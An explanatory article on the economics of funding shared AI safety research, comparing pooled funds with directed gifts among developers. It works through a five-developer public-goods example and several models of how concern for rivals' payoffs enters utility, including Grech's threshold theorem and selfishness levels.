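# Funding shared AI safety research: pooled funds and directed giving among developers who care about one another's payoffs

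## Why developers underfund safety research that all can use

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect and contain systems that do not. The companies that build the most capable systems do some of this research themselves. Much of what it produces is knowledge, such as a training method, a test for a dangerous ability, or a way to monitor a model in use. Once one company publishes such a result, its rivals can use it without having paid for it, which makes the research hard to fund voluntarily. Clean air and disease control present the same difficulty. Developers can contribute voluntarily through a common pool that they all pay into, or through gifts to recipients they each choose. How well either method works depends a good deal on whether developers care about one another's payoffs as well as their own.

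Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, is an example of a safety result that spread widely. Paul Christiano and colleagues described a version of it in 2017. Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that firms have since refined the method extensively and that it remains central to today's leading systems. One company's use of the method does not reduce its availability to others.

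A public good is something everybody can use whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes public goods from club goods and common goods. An academic journal is a club good, because one reader takes nothing from another but the publisher can exclude people who don't pay. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer behind. Safety knowledge mostly fits the definition of a public good, though the paper raises some reservations. The computing power, money and skilled people needed for the research are scarce, and a company that has them keeps them from others. A company can also withhold a finding for a while, for instance through intellectual property, although Blomquist and colleagues expect most findings to spread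 eventually because the field commonly shares preprints and code openly. Some safety measures also make a system more capable, which gives their owner a commercial reason to keep them secret. Other companies can't free-ride on a secret result, but it makes only its owner's systems safer.

Free riding means benefiting from a good without helping to provide it. Suppose a developer spends a month collecting dangerous requests and suitable refusals, then publishes them. Every rival can train on the data the next day without having spent a month collecting it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes this argument about what it calls safety-enhancing data. It adds that developers who spend longer collecting such data are plausibly less competitive, though this depends on how much customers reward safety, which the paper leaves as an open question. Trout (2024) makes the general point in *Insuring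 Uninsurable Risks from AI* that safety research is a public good, so developers face a coordination problem.

Developers probably do not underfund all safety research equally. In his 2025 article, Trout places the shortfall more in exploratory work, such as attempts to design systems with formally verifiable safety guarantees, than in the steady improvement of established techniques. Exploratory work has to be paid for up front, costs the same however many firms use the result, and produces much of its benefit for others. Trout infers the shortfall from these features of the research and does not measure what developers spend. He also writes from a company that insures AI products, and his article argues for mandatory insurance. But the same reasoning is the usual economic case for public research grants.

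### Five developers with one unit each

In a simple example, five developers each have one unit of money, which they can keep or put into a common fund for safety research. Each unit in the fund pays for research worth three units in total, and all five benefit equally, so each gets 0.6. A developer is tempted to keep its unit because contributing it would return only 0.6. With *n* developers and a multiplier *p* (three in this example), each developer's return from a unit in the fund is *p/n*.

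A developer's material payoff is what it ends up with, before any concern for others enters the calculation. Here that is the money it kept plus its benefit from the research. If developer *i* contributes an amount $g_i$ between 0 and 1, its material payoff is

$$x_i = 1 - g_i + \frac{p}{n}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n).$$

A developer that puts in its whole unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, so it loses 0.4. The other four gain 0.6 each, or 2.4 together, so the group is 2 better off.

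| How many give their unit | Payoff of each giver | Payoff of each non-giver | Total for the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 5 |
| One | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Four | 2.4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| All five | 3 | – | 15 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In this example, a developer is better off by 40 percent of any amount it withholds, whatever the other four do. If all five give their unit, a developer that withdraws its own moves from 3 to 3.4. If none gives, each has 1, and a developer that alone gave its unit would drop to 0.6. Self-interested developers therefore all give nothing, and zero giving is the only Nash equilibrium.

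The social optimum is the set of contributions that maximises the sum of material payoffs. In the example, this is full giving, which produces a total of 15, compared with 5 under self-interest. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) find that, for any number of players *n* and any multiplier *p* above one, the best total is exactly *p* times the equilibrium total, as long as *p* is smaller than *n*. So the more productive the research is, the more the group loses by not funding it.

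A developer's interests conflict with the group's only when the multiplier lies between 1 and *n*. Below 1, research is worth less than it costs, so nobody should fund it. Above *n*, every developer gets back more than it puts in, so each pays without prompting. With a multiplier of 3, two developers would each recover 1.5 for every unit they gave, so they would have no problem, but ten developers would each recover only 0.3. Apt and Schäfer interpret their result as showing that the temptation to free ride grows with the number of players.

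That reading suits money that a fund pays out in equal shares better than it suits knowledge. A sixth developer that reads a published safety paper takes nothing away from the first five, so it is more natural to hold each developer's return at 0.6 and let the multiplier rise with the number of readers, to 3.6 with six developers and 6 with ten. The temptation then stays at 0.4 per unit for any number of developers, but the group loses more from giving in to it as the number grows. As long as there are five developers, the two readings give the same numbers.

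A developer has a reason to pay for research against a catastrophe that would ruin it along with everybody else, but it will fund that research alone only if its own share of the benefit covers its cost. In the example, each developer gets back only 0.6 for each unit it spends. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which some members gain enough from a public good to supply it regardless of what others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this part in AI safety, and a very large developer might too. If one of the five developers captured 40 percent of the three units of benefit, it would get back 1.2 for each unit it spent, and it would fund the research alone even if the other four contributed nothing. The example rules this out by assuming equal shares.

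### A common pool or a gift to one recipient

The common fund described above is a pooled fund. It multiplies the total contributions by *p* and returns an equal share to everyone, including those who gave nothing. In directed giving, a developer chooses one or more recipients, and only they receive the multiplied value of its contribution. Grech (2019) illustrates both schemes in *Give and Let Give* with a church congregation. In the pooled version, the congregation fills an alms basket and divides the contents equally, perhaps after someone has multiplied them. In the directed version, each person passes an envelope to the neighbour on the right.

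An AI developer might make a directed gift by paying for a thorough security test of one other company's models, or by adapting a monitoring tool to that company's systems. Such work is not strictly a public good, since the benefit goes to the recipient, but it can be worth just as much in total. In the example, a directed unit costs the giver 1 and brings the recipient 3, so the group gains 2, as it does with the pool. If the five developers form a ring and each gives its unit to the next, each ends with 3 and the total is again 15.

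A developer that contributes to the pool gets 0.6 back from its contribution, while one that gives to a neighbour in the ring gets nothing back. Giving in the ring is therefore riskier. A developer that gives but receives nothing ends with 0, compared with 0.6 if it were the only contributor to the pool. Free riders can also gain more in the ring, where a developer that receives a gift and passes nothing on ends with 4, compared with at most 3.4 in the pool. Purely self-interested developers give nothing under either arrangement, and on these figures directed giving looks harder to sustain. Its possible advantage is that a developer may care much more about one company than about the rest, and can send its money there.

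Whether full giving is a Nash equilibrium depends on how much developers care about one another's material payoffs, and the amount of concern required may differ between the pool and the directed gift. Grech works out the conditions for both, and for arrangements in between, by letting each player put some weight on what the others end up with. There are several ways to write such concern into a payoff.

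The companies' public statements do not show how much weight they give one another's payoffs. Anthropic says it is dedicated to systems that people can rely on, and other leading developers have made similar declarations, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that all of them remain private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Such cooperation could reflect real concern for the other companies or a shared wish to avoid trouble.

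### What the step to AI developers assumes

Grech's paper is about voluntary giving in general and never mentions AI. It suggests applications to the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and the European Union. His players choose once, with no punishment and no reputation to protect. Applying his results to AI developers requires several further assumptions, some of them doubtful.

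The prediction that developers will give nothing assumes that every unit of research is worth as much as the last. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes diminishing returns. The paper treats safety research as a growing stock of knowledge that protects all later models, and a laboratory that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only 1.5 times as fast. Gan chose these figures for illustration rather than estimating them from data, but diminishing returns seem right. If the first small project returns more to a self-interested developer than it costs, the developer will fund it but stop well short of the optimum. This seems closer to how companies behave than spending nothing.

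The example also leaves out safety work that pays for itself in the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because its safety training helps every agency but the fees it can negotiate cover only part of the benefit. The analysis is restricted to lower-impact failures and excludes catastrophic risks. Within those limits, the result narrows the free-riding argument to safety work whose benefits go to others, because a company has good reason to pay for safety that its own customers notice.

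More seriously, the five-developer example leaves out competition, since no developer in it loses when another does well. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes companies for which coming first is worth more than coming second, so a company can lose its place by spending time on safety. That would reduce safety spending even if no developer could free-ride on another's results.

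Concern for others also benefits them only if developers judge correctly what helps. Trout cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning actors decide separately with only partial knowledge of the facts, and the chance that one of them does something harmful by mistake grows with their number. The numerical example avoids this problem by assuming everyone knows that the multiplier is 3, but real developers disagree about which research is worth funding at all.

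Finally, the total of 15 counts only the developers. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as a reason companies may invest too little in preventing them, particularly where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If safety research also protects people outside the five companies, the contributions best for the developers may still be too small for everyone else.

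## How concern for other developers enters a payoff

A developer that cares about a rival ranks the possible outcomes differently, but its material payoff from each outcome stays the same. Economists write this ranking as a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to outcomes the developer prefers. Each developer chooses the contribution that gives it the highest utility, so a Nash equilibrium depends on utilities and not on material payoffs alone. Several formulas are in use, and they differ in when concern matters and what the developer is concerned about.

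### Fixed weights on each payoff

The simplest formula is a weighted sum of material payoffs:

$$u_i = c\,x_i + \sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}\,x_k .$$

Here $c$ is developer *i*'s own weight, $w_{ik}$ is its concern for developer *k*, and the weights add up to one. A developer with an own weight of 0.6 that splits the remaining 0.4 evenly among its four rivals gives each a weight of 0.1. It would then give up one unit only if that brought a single rival more than six. If it put the whole 0.4 on one rival, it would give up one unit for any gain above 1.5 to that rival.

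Apt and Schäfer describe concern with a single number, α. Each player's utility is its own material payoff plus the fraction α of the group's total:

$$u_i = x_i + \alpha\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n).$$

The selfishness level of a game is the smallest amount of concern for one another, α, that players would need for a social optimum to be a Nash equilibrium. Despite its name, it is a property of the game and doesn't measure how selfish the players are. The concept draws on earlier work on altruistic games, including John Ledyard's 1995 survey of public goods experiments.

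A player's own payoff is part of the total, so it carries a weight of 1 + α, while each other player's payoff carries α. Together these weights come to 1 + α*n*. Dividing by that sum leaves the player's ranking of outcomes unchanged and gives

$$c = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha n}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-c}{nc-1}.$$

With five developers and α = 0.2, the weights are 1.2 for the developer itself and 0.2 for each rival, which add up to 2. Dividing by 2 gives an own weight of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1 for each rival, or one sixth of the own weight. This is the same developer as before, and it is exactly at the threshold for full giving in the pool. As α grows, the own weight falls towards one fifth, which is equal weight for everyone. A weighted sum can also describe a developer that values one rival above another or a rival above itself, which no value of α can do.

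Other papers measure the same thing on other scales, and Apt and Schäfer prove how to convert between them. For the developer in the example, the conversions give:

| Utility | Number that describes the developer |
|---|---|
| Own payoff + α × total payoff | α = 0.2 |
| (1 − β) × own payoff + β × average payoff | β = 1/2 |
| (1 − γ) × own payoff + γ × total payoff | γ = 1/6 |
| (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × sum of the others' payoffs | δ = 1/7 |

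So a paper that reports an altruism level of one half and another that reports one seventh may be describing identical players.

Apt and Schäfer point out that a designer could produce the same incentives by redistributing the total payoff, so α does not have to describe a feeling. If five purely self-interested developers signed a contract to put half of their payoffs into a pot and divide it equally, each would keep half of its own payoff and receive a tenth of the total, and so would rank outcomes exactly as a developer with α = 0.2 does.

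### Concern that depends on who is poorer

Under fixed weights, a unit for a struggling rival is worth as much to the developer as a unit for a thriving one. Grech uses a formula in which the struggling rival's unit is worth more. He raises each payoff to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form:

$$u_i = x_i^{\,c} \prod_{k \neq i} x_k^{\,w_{ik}} .$$

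The weights are again at least zero and add up to one. A small extra payment to developer *k* raises this utility in proportion to $w_{ik}/x_k$, so the payment counts twice as much if *k*'s payoff is half as large. When all five payoffs are equal, they cancel out, and a developer with an own weight of 0.6 again values a rival's unit at one sixth of its own. The two formulas give different relative values when payoffs differ.

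Suppose a developer has 1, a rival has fallen to 0.3, and each unit the developer gives becomes three for the rival. With fixed weights of 0.6 on its own payoff and 0.1 on the rival's, the developer gives nothing, because 3 × 0.1 is less than 0.6. With Cobb-Douglas utility, it gives about 0.06, stopping when the rival has about 0.47, half of what the developer has left.

If a rival that the developer cares about has nothing, the whole product is zero, however much the developer has. This can't happen in the pool, where a developer that gives its whole unit still gets at least 0.6 back. It can happen in the ring, when a developer keeps its unit and its neighbour has already passed its own on. A developer with any concern for that neighbour, however slight, would then give something, but this prediction depends on the choice of formula and may not hold for real companies.

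The curvature also depends on the starting level of payoffs, so adding the same constant to every payoff changes how a developer weighs its rivals under Cobb-Douglas utility. Apt and Schäfer show that adding such a constant leaves a game's selfishness level unchanged. If each of the five developers had another 100 units from the rest of its business, the only developer to give would have 100.6 units and each rival 101.6. It would then value a rival's unit at 0.165 of its own, almost exactly one sixth. Cobb-Douglas concern is therefore close to fixed weights for large companies whose contributions are small relative to their revenue.

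Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. Their formula, with λ for the dislike of being behind and μ for the dislike of being ahead, is

$$u_i = x_i - \frac{\lambda}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\mu}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_i - x_j, 0),$$

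where μ is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than λ. In a game between two people, someone who is ahead and has μ = 0.5 doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or hand it over, because handing it over closes the gap by two dollars. Someone who is behind and has λ = 4 would pay a dollar to make the other person lose 1.25.

No single set of weights reproduces this formula, because a developer welcomes a rival's gain while the rival is poorer but dislikes it once the rival is richer. A developer ahead of all the others acts as if it put a weight of 1 − μ on its own payoff and divided μ evenly among the others' payoffs. With μ = 0.4, these are the familiar weights of 0.6 and 0.1. A developer behind all the others puts a negative weight on each of their payoffs. The table shows how much a developer values one more unit for a rival, as a fraction of the value of one more unit for itself.

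| Situation in the pool | Fixed weights | Cobb-Douglas | Inequality aversion (λ = 1, μ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone keeps its unit (it has 3.4, the others 2.4) | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.167 |
| It alone gives its unit (it has 0.6, the others 1.6) | 0.167 | 0.063 | −0.125 |

An inequality-averse developer may therefore be glad to give when the others give but resent giving when they don't. By Fehr and Schmidt's result, two developers with μ below 0.4 are enough to make zero giving the only equilibrium in the five-developer pool, because the other three would mind ending up behind those two more than they would value the research. Fehr and Schmidt worked out the pool's Nash equilibria for inequality-averse players twenty years before Grech remarked that nobody seemed to have done so for players who care about others.

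Fehr and Schmidt leave out people who enjoy being ahead. They believe such people exist but find that these people hardly affect equilibrium in the experiments they study. That is a weaker reason to leave out such preferences when the players are companies that compete for customers. Fehr and Schmidt also leave out intentions, though they accept that people treat a kind act and a hostile one differently even when the payoffs are the same. The theory of intentions available at the time covered only two players and was much harder to apply.

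### Warm glow

A developer might also give because it likes giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, calls this motive "warm glow" and lists it alongside social pressure, guilt and sympathy. In his model, donors may value the total supply of the good as well as their own part in providing it. A simple version for the running example adds a fixed satisfaction *h* for each unit given:

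$$u_i = x_i + h\,g_i .$$

This formula does not include the recipient's payoff. A developer with *h* = 0.5 would pay into the pool, where a unit costs it 0.4 after its own share comes back, but would not give to its neighbour in the ring, where a unit costs it the full 1. It still would not give if the gift became ten times as useful to the neighbour, whereas under any of the other formulas, a developer that cared about the neighbour might then give.

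Warm glow also changes how donors respond to funding from others. A donor that cares only about how much research exists may give less when a government pays for some of it, because the government's money substitutes for its own. Andreoni shows that public money only partly displaces private giving when donors value the act of giving itself. Evren and Minardi (2011) treat warm glow as a taste for the freedom to be selfish. Their donor wants selfish options to be available even when it plans not to take them. A compulsory levy for safety research would give such a donor none of the warm glow that a voluntary gift of the same size would.

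Warm glow and concern both lead people to give, so telling them apart requires an experiment designed for that purpose. In one such experiment, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found that altruism was the main reason for giving and that warm glow was weak.

### Whether concern counts as welfare

If developers care about one another, the sum of their material payoffs leaves out something they value. One could instead find the social optimum by maximizing the sum of their utilities.

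When every developer cares equally about every other, adding up utilities instead of payoffs doesn't change which outcome is best. With five developers and α = 0.2, it doubles every total, from 5 to 10 under zero giving and from 15 to 30 under full giving. Apt and Schäfer show that for *n* developers, the total for every outcome is multiplied by 1 + α*n*.

When concern is unequal, adding up utilities counts some developers' payoffs more than others'. Suppose all five developers have fixed weights, with 0.6 on their own payoff. Four of them put their remaining 0.4 on company A, and A spreads its own 0.4 evenly over those four. The sum then counts A's payoff 2.2 times (0.6 from A and 0.4 from each of the other four), but each of the others' payoffs only 0.7 times. Taking a unit from one of the four and giving a third of it to A would therefore raise total utility, even if the rest were wasted.

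The choice of standard also affects who should pay. In the ring, with a multiplier of 3, A's gift to its neighbour would cost 2.2 and bring 2.1, so A should keep its money. In the pool, A should give at a multiplier of 3, but at a multiplier of 2 it should keep its unit while the other four pay. By the material total, all five should give in each of these cases, because every unit produces more than it costs.

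Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues for counting only private valuations if people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. The 2004 working version begins with Alice and Bob, who share a flat and could rent a larger one for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for a room of their own in it and $50 for the other to have one. The benefits total $300 with the $50s included and $200 without them. If they take the flat and split the extra rent, each pays $125 for something worth $100 and is also sorry about the other's loss. Both are worse off, even though the $300 total exceeds the extra rent. That total includes the pleasure each takes in the other's room but leaves out the regret each feels about the other's rent.

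The same mistake is easy to make with safety research. If each of five developers gains 0.6 from a unit in the pool and gives each rival's gain a weight of one sixth, each would value the unit at 1, with 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for the other four. These valuations add up to 5, although the developers' own gains total only 3. If the work cost 4 and they split the bill equally, each would pay 0.8 for a benefit of 0.6.

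Surveys can run into this problem too. Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, show that an altruist who respects other people's preferences will report only a private benefit if told that everybody pays exactly what the project is worth to them. If the altruist thinks others will pay less than the project is worth to them, the reported value rises. In their numerical illustration, a person with a true valuation of about 198 would vote for a uniform charge of up to about 264. With different numbers, the altruist would understate their valuation because they expect the charge to hurt the other person. Anyone asking AI companies what a shared safety fund is worth to them would therefore have to specify what the other companies would pay.

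The economist Michael Hanemann, whom Bergstrom cites, objects that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as one based on any other motive. Bergstrom notes in an earlier paper, *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers* (1970), that if two people both care about a third, the third person's income is like a public good to them. On that view, counting A's payoff several times is not an error, because several companies benefit when A does well.

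A change can also fail the private test even though no company opposes it. Suppose company B has 1, company A has 0.2, and B has Cobb-Douglas utility with a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on A. B gives up 0.1, and 0.09 of it reaches A. The material total falls by 0.01, so the change fails the test. But B's utility rises from about 0.53 to about 0.57, A is also better off, and no company is worse off if the other three don't care either way.

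Bergstrom accepts that the private test can miss improvements of this kind. Passing it guarantees that a project can benefit everyone if the costs are divided suitably, but some projects that fail could do so too. He replies that many of the missed gains come from redistribution and don't need the project, since B could give A money directly without losing a tenth of it. Comparing private benefits with costs at the margin correctly shows whether there should be more or less of a public good once no transfer of money alone would please everybody, under standard assumptions about diminishing returns. Even then, the test can miss large changes that would benefit everyone.

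The material total seems the better standard for comparing pools and directed gifts. Full giving raises every developer's material payoff from 1 to 3 in both the pool and the ring, so all five prefer it to zero giving under any set of positive weights. The two standards differ only on whether a popular company should be excused from giving and how much waste is acceptable to excuse it. A standard that counts concern would also make the optimum depend on feelings that no one can observe directly. However, the material total leaves out some improvements that the developers themselves would want.

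Counting warm glow has odder results. With *h* = 0.5, a fund that turned each unit into 0.9 units' worth of research would raise total utility by 0.4 for every unit it received. The donors' satisfaction may be real, but it would come from funding research worth less than it cost. Bishop (2018) notes that economists still disagree about whether values that arise from warm glow belong in economic value. Counting inequality aversion can make useful research look harmful. If one developer with λ = 4 gives alone and the other four have μ = 0.4, the material total rises from 5 to 7, while the total of utilities falls from 5 to 2.6.

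The argument against counting concern is weakest where developers care about one another's safety rather than one another's payoffs. Johansson and Kriström call a person paternalistic if they care about one aspect of somebody's life, such as health, whatever that person would choose. They treat paternalistic concern as a benefit separate from the private one. A company that wants its rivals' models to be secure, even if the rivals would rather have the money, is paternalistic in much the same way. According to Bergstrom, the economist Michael Jones-Lee found that when concern focuses on safety, the right measure of benefit lies between the private total and the total that includes concern in full.

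## The pooled fund

Grech writes $\pi_i$ for the amount that developer *i* pays into the pooled fund, so the material payoff given earlier becomes

$$x_i = 1-\pi_i+\frac{p}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j .$$

The developer keeps $1-\pi_i$ and gets $p/n$ for every unit in the fund, including its own. In the running example, with five developers and a multiplier of 3, $p/n$ is 0.6.

### How much concern is enough

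With fixed weights, it takes one line of algebra to find out whether a developer wants to give. For each unit it pays in, its own payoff changes by $-1+p/n$, which counts with weight *c*, and each rival's payoff rises by $p/n$, which counts with weight $w_{ik}$. The change in its utility is

$$c\left(-1+\frac{p}{n}\right)+\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}\,\frac{p}{n}\;=\;-c+\frac{p}{n}\Big(c+\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}\Big)\;=\;\frac{p}{n}-c .$$

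The last step uses the fact that the weights add up to one. A developer therefore gives its whole unit if its own weight is below $p/n$, gives nothing if its own weight is above $p/n$, and is indifferent if the two are equal. In the running example, a developer whose own weight is 0.6 is indifferent because its weighted loss, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, equals its four rivals' total weighted gain, 4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

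A developer's willingness to give depends only on the total weight it places on its rivals, because the pool benefits every company equally. A developer that puts its whole 0.4 on one rival gives as readily as one that spreads it over all four. Whoever sets up a pool therefore needs to know how much developers care about others in total, but not whom they care about.

A purely self-interested developer has an own weight of one, so it gives only if the multiplier is at least *n*. A developer that weighs all *n* companies equally has an own weight of $1/n$ and gives whenever the multiplier is at least 1, which is when the research is worth its cost. Developers that put even less weight on themselves can give too much. With five developers and a multiplier of 0.9, a developer gives if its own weight is at most 0.18, so a group with own weights of 0.15 would give all its money to research worth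 less than it cost. Grech calls full giving a "pessimum" when the multiplier is below 1.

The other developers' contributions have dropped out too, so a developer with fixed weights doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. In most games of this kind, players do need to guess. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies altruistic players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Neither player knows how altruistic the other is. If a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by defecting on a cooperator, cooperating is attractive mainly to someone who expects the other to cooperate. Hashidate shows that the same payoffs and the same accurate beliefs about altruism can then support both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium. In the linear pool, that loss and gain are equal, at 0.4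 each in the running example.

### Grech's theorem and why it holds

Grech proves that the same threshold applies under Cobb-Douglas utility, where the result is less obvious because a developer's willingness to give depends on how rich everyone is. His Theorem 1, applied to the pool, has two parts:

- If every developer's own weight is at least $p/n$, zero giving is a Nash equilibrium.
- If every developer's own weight is at most $p/n$, full giving is a Nash equilibrium.

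If every developer's own weight is strictly above the threshold, the only pure equilibrium (one in which no developer picks its contribution at random) is for all of them to give nothing. If every own weight is strictly below the threshold, the only pure equilibrium is for all of them to give the full amount.

The proof starts from the effect of a slightly larger contribution on the developer's utility:

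$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial \pi_i}=u_i\left[\frac{p}{n}\left(\frac{c}{x_i}+\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{w_{ik}}{x_k}\right)-\frac{c}{x_i}\right].$$

When all payoffs are equal, they cancel, so the sign depends only on whether $p/n$ exceeds $c$, as with fixed weights.

It follows that nobody giving and everybody giving are both equilibria. If nobody gives, everyone has 1, and a developer with an own weight of at least $p/n$ has no reason to start. Giving would make it poorer than the others, and the poorer it became, the more it would want its money back. If everybody gives, everyone has $p$. A developer that withheld some of its unit would become richer than its rivals, which under Cobb-Douglas utility would strengthen its wish to give.

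To rule out other equilibria, Grech looks at the poorest developer. Suppose every own weight is above $p/n$ and the developers' contributions are in equilibrium. The others all have at least as much as the poorest developer, so the sum in the formula is no larger than it would be if everyone were equally poor. The expression in square brackets is therefore negative for the poorest developer. That developer would cut any contribution it was making, so in equilibrium it must be giving nothing. But all developers get the same amount out of the pool, so the poorest is the one that paid in the most, which means nobody gave anything.

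When every own weight is below $p/n$, the same reasoning applies to the richest developer, which is the one that paid the least into the pool. Its rivals have no more than it does, so it wants to keep giving until it has nothing left. The others paid in at least as much, so they must have given everything too.

Grech's proof also covers giving circles of smaller reach, where players receive different amounts and the poorest player need not be the one that gave the most. If the poorest player gives nothing, the next player around the ring receives no more than the poorest does, because it has the same donors except for one, who is replaced by a player who gives nothing. The next player is therefore just as poor, so it gives nothing either. Repeating the argument for each neighbour in turn shows that nobody in the ring gives.

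The argument also requires every payoff to be positive, which is always true in the pool. Otherwise, a developer's utility could be zero whatever it did, and the developer would have no reason to change a contribution that made no sense.

### The same threshold as a selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer start from full giving and ask how strongly a player is tempted to leave it. They divide what the player would gain by what the group would lose and call the result the "appeal factor" of the move. If a developer withholds an amount *d* from the pool, it gains $(1-p/n)\,d$ and the total of material payoffs falls by $(p-1)\,d$. A developer that adds α times the total to its own payoff stays put if

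$$\alpha\,(p-1)\,d\;\geq\;\Big(1-\frac{p}{n}\Big)d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha\;\geq\;\frac{1-p/n}{p-1}.$$

The amount *d* cancels, so the ratio of the developer's gain to the group's loss is the same whether it withholds a little or everything. The fraction on the right is the selfishness level of the pool for any multiplier between 1 and *n*. In the running example, a developer that withdraws its unit gains 0.4 and lowers the group's total payoff by 2, so the selfishness level is 0.2.

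This agrees with Grech's condition. When α equals the selfishness level, 1 + α equals $p(n-1)/\big(n(p-1)\big)$ and 1 + α*n* equals $(n-1)/(p-1)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the own weight, $p/n$. An α of 0.2 and an own weight of 0.6 are therefore the same threshold.

Apt and Schäfer's definition requires only that some equilibrium be a social optimum. At exactly α = 0.2, developers are indifferent to how much they give, so every combination of contributions is an equilibrium, from full giving to none at all. Above 0.2, full giving is the only equilibrium. Requiring every equilibrium to be a social optimum would therefore make no practical difference in the pool, though it would in games where players can get stuck at a bad equilibrium however much they care about one another.

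They also sketch a measure that involves no concern for others, the smallest proportional gain that players would have to ignore for the optimum to hold. In the pool, it is $(1-p/n)/p$. A developer that stops giving while the others give in full raises its payoff from 3 to 3.4, or about 13 percent. If all five companies ignored gains of that size out of inertia, a full fund would stay full, but an empty one would also stay empty.

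### All or nothing

If all five developers have an own weight of 0.59, they put in all five units and end with a total of 15. At 0.61, they put in nothing and end with a total of 5, although each still places 39 percent of its weight on its rivals. Grech calls such equilibria "bang-bang". When the developers all have the same own weight, partial funding is an equilibrium only if that weight is exactly 0.6.

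With fixed weights, the last cent costs and brings the same as the first, so a developer that wants to give the first also wants to give the last. The result is more surprising with Cobb-Douglas utility, because a single developer may then prefer to give only part of its unit. Suppose each developer has an own weight of 0.61, spreads the rest evenly over the other four, and expects them to give everything. Its best choice is to give 0.875. But all five reason the same way, and if each expects the others to give 0.875, its best choice is 0.76. Each always wants to give a little less than the rest, so if they kept adjusting, their contributions would reach zero in the thirteenth round. With an own weight of 0.59, each wants to give a little more than the rest, and the same process would fill an empty fund in fourteen rounds.

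An empty fund is therefore poor evidence that developers are indifferent to one another's payoffs, because they may care a good deal but not quite enough to contribute.

A small subsidy could also have a large effect on a group near the threshold. If an outside donor added 2 percent to every contribution, each unit would pay for research worth 3.06, and the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.612. Five developers with own weights of 0.61 would then give everything. The donor would spend 0.1, and the developers' total would rise from 5 to 15.3. A real fund is unlikely to see such a large effect, because the calculation assumes that all five developers have the same own weight, just above the original threshold.

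Grech leaves out groups in which some developers pass the threshold and others fail it, so the theorem does not cover them. In such groups, each developer follows its own threshold if the weights are fixed, but with Cobb-Douglas utility its choice also depends on what the others do.

Grech gives every player the same budget, and this assumption also affects the result. Suppose each of the five developers has Cobb-Douglas utility, with a weight of 0.7 on its own payoff and the rest spread evenly over the others'. With equal budgets, none of them would give. If one has two units and the others have one each, the richer developer gives a third of a unit because its rivals have so much less, and the other four still give nothing. With fixed weights, none of them would give even with these unequal budgets.

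### More developers, same multiplier

If the multiplier stays at 3 while the number of developers grows, each developer receives less from each unit given, so developers must care more about one another's payoffs to give in full. The table gives this requirement in three forms. The last column assumes that a developer cares equally about all its rivals.

| Developers | Highest own weight that allows full giving | Lowest α | Least a developer must value a rival's unit, relative to its own |
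|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.485 | 0.33 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0.33 |

In general, as the group grows, α rises towards $1/(p-1)$ and the own weight falls towards zero. The two measures describe the same developers, although the own weights look far more demanding. In a very large group, a developer gets almost nothing back from the unit it contributes, so it pays about 1 and brings the others about 3 in total. It will contribute if it values a rival's unit at a third or more of its own. A developer that cares this much about each of 99 rivals puts about 3 percent of its weight on itself.

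How much size hurts a pool therefore depends on how developers' concern for one another changes as more of them join. If they value a unit of payoff to any rival at a quarter of a unit to themselves, the pool works with up to nine developers and fails with ten. If they value it at half, the pool works at any size. If they instead have a fixed amount of concern to share out, so that the weight on their own payoff stays at 0.5 however many rivals they have, the pool fails once there are seven developers. This last case, the least favorable to the pool, seems closer to how people usually care about others.

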